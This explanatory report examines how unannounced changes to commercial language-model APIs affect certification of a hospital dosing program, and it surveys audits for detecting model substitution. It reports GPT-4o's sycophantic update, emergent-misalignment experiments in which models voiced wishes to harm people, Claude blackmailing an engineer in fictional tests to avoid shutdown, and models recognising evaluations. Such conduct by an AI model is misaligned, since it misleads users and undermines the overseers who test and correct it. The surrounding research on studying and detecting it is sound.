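| Deleted reasoning, 2026 | Fault | Yes, by inspecting the requests | Probably, by keeping an older version of Claude Code |
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | Product decision | Yes, from the notice | Yes, by choosing another setting |
| Limit on answer length, 2026 | Product decision | Perhaps, from shorter answers or the prompt | Probably, by keeping an older version |
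| Hidden limits on Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguard | Not from the response | No |
| Visible fallback on Fable 5 | Safeguard | Yes, from the response or the log | The fallback, yes, on the API; the block itself, no |

The customer's options depended largely on where the change happened. Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer, and Anthropic fixed its problems in numbered releases, so a developer might have been able to keep an old release or return to one, as with a library. The faults of 2025 were on the servers. Customers could have avoided most of them by using Amazon's or Google's cloud, but nobody could have known that in early August.

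For the visible safeguards, fallback on the API is optional, so the hospital could leave it off. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and the customer can't turn it off. Claude Code recorded the switch between models as a separate event in its log, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

A contract requiring the provider to give notice of every change to the serving stack would work for product decisions, and for many safeguards if the provider didn't need to act urgently or in secret. It would do little about faults, because Anthropic couldn't have given notice of faults it didn't know about. The supplier would still need to keep testing the live service, with enough notes to find an error that affects fewer than one request in a hundred, or have someone check every weight before the pump uses it.

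## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: side effects that the tests missed

Most of the changes to Claude left the model's weights unchanged. In April 2025 OpenAI deliberately changed the weights of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the new version in several ways before releasing it, but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

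### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's follow-up of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened in training.

OpenAI updates GPT-4o through post-training. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

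Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and an agreeable one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 4 and the agreeable one 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. At 30%, the agreeable answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward agreeable answers.

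The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An assessor reconstructing that week would have to distinguish at least three configurations: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with the emergency prompt.

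### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But one measure in such tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just trained the model on that kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on that measure.

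Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

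That promise deals with the problem OpenAI had just found. The company also admitted that its evaluations won't catch everything and that it expects to learn some things about subtle changes only from real use. This may be tolerable for a chatbot that its maker can roll back in a day, but a hospital can't wait for complaints to reveal an error in a drug dose.

### Which model names were affected

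The model was called GPT-4o in ChatGPT both before and after the update. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later said that it hadn't announced the update more actively because it expected a subtle effect, and that the notes had contained too little information.

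API customers could use the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which Willison (2025) describes as providing access to the model used for ChatGPT. OpenAI's release note for the previous update, on 27 March, said the alias had received that update too. A developer using the alias could reasonably have feared that the April update had also changed it, but could not have confirmed this from OpenAI's April release notes or its two accounts of the update, which don't mention the API. Dated snapshots such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` should have stayed the same.

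OpenAI had a similar surprise a few weeks later with a smaller model, o4-mini. It released a new snapshot to improve the length of the model's answers, then withdrew it within a week because its monitoring tools were flagging more content. An engineer reviewing a change to answer length would probably not have made harmful content a priority for retesting.

### Change impact analysis on weights

Change impact analysis works in aviation because the interfaces in modular code limit what a change can affect. An engineer who changes a rounding function can trace every call to it without rechecking the rest of the program.

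A neural network has no such internal boundaries between tasks. The weights that help GPT-4o comfort an unhappy user also help it read a nurse's note. Training adjusts these weights to raise the reward on one set of prompts, and the model then uses the adjusted weights to answer every other prompt. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but training determines which fraction, and engineers don't reserve one part for medicine and another for small talk.

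Suppose the hospital's supplier asks the model to extract a child's weight and to question any figure that looks wrong for the child's age. A nurse writes that a three-year-old weighs 44 kilograms and adds "a bit heavy, but should be fine". The old model questions the figure. A more agreeable model might accept the nurse's reassurance, and if the nurse had meant pounds, the pump would deliver more than twice the correct dose. A release note about memory and science problems would not have led the supplier to retest how the model handles such reassurance.

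The provider can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get an exact list of differences, but the list is billions of numbers long and doesn't show what the model will now do differently. In its August 2024 release note for an earlier GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would like to tell users exactly how the answers had changed, but that working out how to measure and describe such changes was "an ongoing area of research".

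### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues published evidence that a change in one part of a model's behavior can spread to others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for Python code with code that had security holes. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A second copy, fine-tuned on secure code, did not. They called the effect "emergent misalignment".

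The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, and 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect advice in any of the fields made the model misaligned, as measured on 44 unrelated questions, while training on correct advice did not. One copy, trained on bad car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when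 a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot by skimming the training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test with 12 open models and found that the effect was much less common than these results suggest. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on 5,400 examples of secure code. The secure copy served as a control, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They ran the whole experiment twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events during training.

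Only two of the 12 models became clearly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in only one:

| Model | Points lost, first run | Points lost, second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The two runs of Llama-3.1-70B had different outcomes, but an analyst with the full training data and every setting except the seed would have had to give the same forecast for both. This should worry anyone who hopes to do change impact analysis from a description of the training.

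The two models at the top of the table both use only some of their weights for each token, so this design didn't contain the effect. Larger models were generally more susceptible. GPT-4o again became misaligned, and its rate of misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points on the main test and 23.1 points on a test of deception.

Schreiber and Goldstein mainly argue that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight of 40 training steps and still showed no measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned. But when they trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no stopping point both prevented this and kept 90% of the learning. The medical training was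 closer in subject to the test questions about harm and safety, which probably explains much of the difference.

These experiments used deliberately bad training data, unlike a provider's ordinary updates. Wang and colleagues found that text written by people made models broadly misaligned only if the training left the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. It would therefore be wrong to expect every update to make a model malicious. The experiments are useful to a certifier because they show that changing a model's behavior on one subject can also change it on others, which tests of the first subject alone won't detect.

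Researchers are making some progress in predicting where the effects will appear. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and found that one, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. It sometimes indicated misalignment before their ordinary tests did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This is the closest thing so far to change impact analysis for weights. It requires access to the model's internals, which API customers don't have, and the work so far predicts misalignment rather than, for example, errors in reading handwritten abbreviations.

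### Broad training with narrow effects

A change can also have less effect than its makers want. Anthropic found this when trying to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

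Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misalignment in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Training on a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, generalized much better. It produced equally good results on the blackmail-style tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit, even though the examples looked much less like the tests.

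The effects of the same kind of training can also generalize in one company's model but not in another's. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems improved its alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In early experiments, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little such effect. One OpenAI model scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about aligned AI or misaligned AI.

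Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, concludes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, says the company's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team now wants to use its knowledge of model internals to predict the effects of training, but this is a research goal, and providers could not yet give such predictions to a certifier.

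The hospital needs a repair that changes neither too little nor too much. If the provider trains the model to stop reading pounds as kilograms, the repair might work for "44 lb" but fail for "44 pounds", or it might work for both but also make the model convert figures that were already in kilograms. Neither the supplier nor a regulator asked to approve retraining in advance can tell from the description of the repair which test results to keep.

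### How many tests a replacement needs

The safe course is to repeat every test that involves the model, but the number of trials needed grows quickly as the permitted error rate falls. If the model has a chance p of misreading a randomly chosen note, and the notes are independent, the chance that it reads n notes without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model reads all n notes correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate p is the value at which that result would have had a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

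| Notes read without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To show that the model misreads fewer than one note in 10,000, the supplier therefore needs to test it on about 30,000 notes without an error. If the model makes one error, the test needs about 47,000 notes. A much smaller test would be easy to pass by luck, since a model that misreads exactly one note in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of reading 1,000 notes correctly.

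An API can process 30,000 notes quickly, but establishing the correct answers is slow. If a nurse needs two minutes to check each note, the work takes 1,000 hours. The supplier can reuse the notes for the next model, but only while they remain a fair sample. If the supplier has adjusted its prompt until those notes pass, or the provider has trained on them, an error-free second run no longer shows how the program handles notes it hasn't seen. In principle, the supplier needs 30,000 fresh trials for each replacement, which may come within weeks, as DeepSeek's customers found.

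The calculation also assumes that the test notes represent the hospital's real ones. If 2% of real notes give the weight in pounds and none of the test notes do, the 30,000 successes are no evidence that the system handles pounds correctly. The tests may also not be independent, since 300 notes from one nurse with one set of abbreviations provide less information than 300 notes from different nurses. Statisticians have ways to deal with this, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does not assume independence.

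Unlike a maths library, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. The supplier can reduce this risk by avoiding obviously artificial cases and sending old notes through the ordinary service, since these would be hard to distinguish from real work.

### Carrying evidence from the old version to the new

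Assessing the new model from scratch seems wasteful if the old model has read a million notes with few errors and the provider has good reason to think the new one is better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out how much an assessor can safely rely on the old system's record when judging its replacement. In one of their examples, the owner of a nuclear reactor replaces the software in its safety shutdown system with a version that does the same job.

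The assessor states how confident they are in the old system, for example 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and how confident they are that the new system is no worse. Many combinations of failure rates for the two systems are compatible with these beliefs. Littlewood and colleagues find the combination that gives the new system the highest expected failure rate, so that the assessor can't be accused of choosing convenient assumptions. They then update that figure after the new system passes some tests.

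| Tests passed by the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the worst case allows for the new system always failing. Ten successful tests make that very unlikely, so the figure drops sharply. But no number of successful tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has said only that the old system is at least that good and the new one is no worse.

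To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, an assessor has to specify more about the old system, such as how likely each possible failure rate is or how likely it is to have no faults at all. It would be hard to argue that a language model has no faults. If the assessor instead assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, with an average of about one failure in 1,000, the reduction in testing depends heavily on confidence that the new system is no worse. At 90% confidence, the assessor needs 100,000 successful tests to claim a rate of about 1.1 in 10,000, whereas the ordinary calculation at 99% confidence needs only about 40,000. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a claim of 2.6 in 100,000, for which the ordinary calculation needs 175,000. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, but in this example an improvement that is only probable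 doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that it is too optimistic to give a new system the old system's probabilities and then update them with test results, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in ten uses. After 100 successful tests, an assessor who gave the new system those same probabilities would expect it to fail about once in 380,000 uses, because a system that failed once in ten uses would almost certainly have been caught. But the new system might be perfect if the old one is, and fail once in 100 uses if the old one fails once in ten. It would then be better than the old system, but even if it were imperfect it would have a good chance of passing all 100 tests, so the expected failure rate afterwards would be about one in 370.

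To use the method, the assessor must assume that both systems do the same job in the same conditions and that the tests represent real use. Littlewood and colleagues mention a case where engineers misjudged the conditions. They reused an inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

For an AI model, the hardest assumption to justify is the confidence that the replacement is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on evidence such as the developer's record of successful repairs. At the time of the rollback, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if all five had been improvements, the formula for clean test results would still allow up to 45% of such updates to make the model worse. Littlewood and colleagues also point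 out that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable. An example is the model that makes fewer errors but no longer returns the blanks the dosing program was designed to catch.

They consider strong confidence more reasonable when the new system is the old one with extra safety checks, although a badly designed check can still cause a failure. For example, the hospital's supplier could add code that compares each child's weight with the normal range for their age and asks the nurse about anything outside it. An engineer can read that code and see that it can only add questions. This is a much better reason to carry over the old results than a provider's assurance that its new model is an improvement.

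## Testing from outside whether a model has been swapped

The supplier starts this retesting only when it knows that the model has changed. If the provider doesn't announce a change, the supplier can detect it only from the API's answers. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, some of them cheap enough to run every hour.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 skipped the reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. GPT-4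 also made more formatting mistakes when writing code, but improved on questions that require combining several facts.

Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving or declining, although some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that its ability had declined. The study's first version had tested the models only on prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A test containing only primes made this change look like a collapse in mathematical skill. In the coding test, the June version had added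 explanatory text around its code, and the study counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

The figures above come from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on that set, so the March version did better than guessing. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composites in that range have one. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easier composites. The June version might also have done so if it had reasoned as instructed.

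A change in a model's behaviour can matter to a product even when the model's ability is unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such a change might break software built on an API. If the dosing program expects "20" and receives a sentence containing "20", it may fail even though the model read the note correctly.

The study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly published as different snapshots. It measured how much behaviour can change between versions, but it wasn't designed to detect unannounced model changes by a provider.

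### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats whether a model has been swapped as a standard statistical problem. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two samples of answers could have come from the same distribution. Because sampling is random, a single differing answer doesn't prove that the model was swapped.

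The test needs a measure of distance between the samples. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match. In an invented example, two answers from the trusted copy match at 40% of positions on average, two answers from the API at 42%, and one answer from each source at 38%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero.

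To decide whether 0.06 is large, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With an average of ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against deliberate changes such as compressing the weights.

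They also fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Detection is easier if the auditor doesn't have to guess which subject the provider retrained the model on. The result also fits the evidence that training on one subject alters answers on others.

In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from one Perplexity endpoint were about as far from those of the original Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

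The method has two practical weaknesses. It sends each prompt several times, which a provider could notice, and it loses power if the provider substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses both by sending each prompt only once. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model, then scores every reply, including the API's, by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens its tokens appear. If the API's reply scores higher than 73 of 100 local replies, its rank is 0.73. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the models are the same, and bunch together if the API's replies are consistently more or less predictable than the copy's.

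The audit prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a provider would struggle to recognise them and send only them to the genuine model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the rank test detected partial substitution better than Gao and colleagues' test. But the auditor must be able to run the claimed model locally, which rules out Claude and GPT.

### Honest providers that look dishonest

Both tests compare the API with one particular way of running the model, but honest providers run models in many ways. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five small open models. Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials, and the rank test did so in 8. For three of the five models, Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model even when the system prompt was just a single space.

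*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit designed to tolerate such differences. The audit assumes that an honest provider's settings shift all the replies together, while a provider that substitutes another model for some requests produces a few replies that stand out from the rest.

The auditor again needs the weights of the claimed model, but only text from the API. The first step is to run each reply through the claimed model and ask how surprising it is. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high values. At each position the model also has an expected surprisal, H, and a variance, σ². Adding these up over the whole reply gives the excess surprisal and its variance:

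S = Σ(s − H) and V = Σσ²

The standardised score, z = S/√V, measures how many standard deviations more surprising the reply is than the model's own writing would be.

For example, if a model chose each token of a 30-token reply from two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, it should pick the unlikely option about three times. A reply with three unlikely picks has a score of 0. In a reply with eight, S is about 11.0 and √V about 3.6, so z is 3.04. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one genuine reply in 740 would score above 3.

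But the provider might set a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 1.5, the unlikely option in the example has a probability of about 19%. A genuine reply would then contain five or six unlikely tokens on average, and one with eight would score only about 1.1. The second step therefore estimates the temperature. The auditor calculates all the scores at each of 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and picks the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero.

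This alignment removes a shift that affects every reply. It is less likely to hide a few replies that came from another model, because a temperature high enough to make those look normal would make the genuine replies look too predictable. Without alignment, the audit's power against the main substitutes fell to zero in three of the four test settings.

In the third step, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts, number formats and repetition penalties. For each configuration, they simulated many honest audits and found the count that 95% of them did not exceed. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 replies, it was between five and eight, depending on the model and reply length.

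The choice of configurations affects how often the audit raises false alarms. In the setting with short replies, it wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time when Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, and 3.5% of the time when they included them.

### How well API-TAIL worked

Mei and colleagues tested the audit on 26 honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 0.069. To measure power, they mixed replies from other models into genuine ones. The table gives the power of a 200-request audit when another model answers 10% of the requests for Qwen3.8-27B.

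| Model answering in its place | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with another design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

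For Gemma, power was at least 0.89 against every substitute. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. Mei and colleagues also gave Gao's test and the rank test the same list of legitimate configurations, and both then had no power against 10% substitution by the main substitutes.

As the last row of the table shows, the audit almost never detected the previous release when replies were long and the developer hosted it. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help, and even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests, power was only 0.07. The same release was much easier to detect when a third-party provider hosted it, so detection depends partly on how the host runs the substitute. This is a serious gap for certification, because a supplier should expect changes from one release to the next.

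API-TAIL's purpose also differs slightly from the certifier's. It tests whether customers are getting the model they pay for, so it is designed to ignore changes in temperature and repetition penalties. The hospital would want to know about both. For instance, a repetition penalty could make the model less likely to copy a number that has already appeared in the conversation.

Some endpoints that Mei and colleagues left out of the main test show the same difference. One provider documented that it adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short replies and 99% on long ones. Those flags are arguably unfair to the provider but useful to a certifier. Endpoints serving weights compressed to four bits almost always passed on short replies, so a certifier who relied on the audit with short replies would almost always have missed the compression.

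### Repeating an audit

A supplier can compensate for low power by repeating the audit, but this also raises the chance of a false alarm. In the short-reply setting, the power against the previous release from the third-party provider was 0.33, and the highest false-alarm rate among the honest Qwen endpoints was 0.035. If the supplier runs five independent audits at these rates and investigates after any alarm, the chance of an investigation is about 0.86 when the previous release has been swapped in and about 0.16 when the endpoint is honest.

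If the provider is substituting, the chance that all five audits miss it is 0.67⁵, or about 0.135, so the supplier detects the substitution with a probability of about 0.87. If the provider is honest, the chance of no alarm is 0.965⁵, or about 0.84, which leaves a 0.16 chance of a false accusation. A stricter rule can be better:

| When the supplier investigates | Chance of detecting substitution | Chance of a false alarm |
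|---|---|---|
| After an alarm in a single audit | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| After any alarm in five audits | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| After at least two alarms in five audits | 0.53 | 0.011 |
| After any alarm in 30 daily audits | more than 0.999 | 0.66 |

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute at this rate. Flagging every endpoint with at least one alarm in five audits would catch about 43 of them, but would also flag about 155 honest endpoints, so nearly four out of five flags would be wrong. Requiring at least two alarms would catch about 27 and flag only about 11 honest endpoints.

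These calculations optimistically assume that the audits are independent. An honest provider whose settings fall outside the list used for calibration may trigger the alarm repeatedly. The provider with its own system prompt would almost certainly fail at least two audits out of five. Repeating the audit also doesn't help if its power is zero, as in the worst case in the earlier table.

### Obscure facts and choices of tool

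Two other methods from 2026 look for behavior that persists when settings change. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge and keeps the questions it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, since another model is unlikely to repeat the same mistake. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged models.

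The method uses the official API as its trusted source, so it works for closed models bought through a reseller. Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found that seven were inconsistent with the official versions. Six of those seven were sold as Claude models. They say that finding the cause would take further evidence.

AgentProv compares models by how they choose tools. The auditor offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records how often it picks each one. With 1,000 requests per model, the method distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models. It gave one false alarm in the 15 trials with altered system prompts. Wang and colleagues stress that a rejection doesn't prove substitution, because other settings can affect the choice of tool, and say that the test can't be used on a closed model without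 a trusted reference.

If the hospital's supplier buys Claude from a reseller, it can compare the reseller's outputs with those of Anthropic's official API. If the supplier buys directly from Anthropic, it has no second copy to compare with, because when Anthropic changes the model, the official API changes too.

### Following a closed model over time

Gao and colleagues point out that the supplier can still use an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, but collecting whole answers often enough to monitor a service is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method for APIs that return token probabilities with their answers.

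Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the program compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

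Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed no change between June and December 2025, while a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure showed one. This is evidence that OpenAI kept that snapshot fixed, although the test was set to ignore small shifts. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

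Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the text a model returns. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token. But for some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that small rounding differences determine which one is chosen, so the answer varies between requests. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two answers appears.

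One such prompt isn't enough, because three requests will return the same token a quarter of the time even if the tie still holds. The chance of this happening on all five of five prompts is about one in 1,000 if the prompts are independent, so the researchers use five prompts with three requests each. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

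In a wider search, Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. They left out the more expensive endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the flagship models that a medical supplier would probably choose. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

A supplier may prefer a ready-made service. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repeatedly fingerprints an API's answers, accumulates evidence of a change, and keeps records that compliance staff can use. These records would help an assessor reconstruct which model answered on a given date.

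All these monitors measure only change since the first sample, so if the API was already misconfigured that day, the fault becomes part of the baseline. The supplier should therefore take its first sample when validation testing begins and another when it ends, to check that all the tests ran on the same model. It also shouldn't expect hourly monitoring to find faults as rare as Anthropic's misrouting was in its first weeks.

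### Changed output, changed model, reduced safety

If the supplier's monitor raises an alarm and repeated tests agree, the supplier can be fairly confident that the API's output has changed, but it doesn't yet know whether the model has. Chauvin and colleagues say that tracking probabilities can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or serving software. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on identifying the models inside coding agents, says that evidence about a model's family doesn't establish its version, and that similar behaviour doesn't establish that two models share the same weights. To prove which weights ran, the supplier would need cryptographic or hardware evidence, which requires the provider's help.

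The alarm also does not mean that the dosing program has become less safe. When Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a coding test, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracy was (R² = 0.392). GPT-3.5's answers also changed a great deal between March and June 2023, and those on prime numbers became much better. The supplier has to run its nurses' notes again and look at the errors to learn whether the new behaviour is dangerous. It should also run a sample of notes on days without an alarm, because a provider could retrain a medical filter without affecting the reply to the letter "x".

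## Holding the weights, or proving which weights ran

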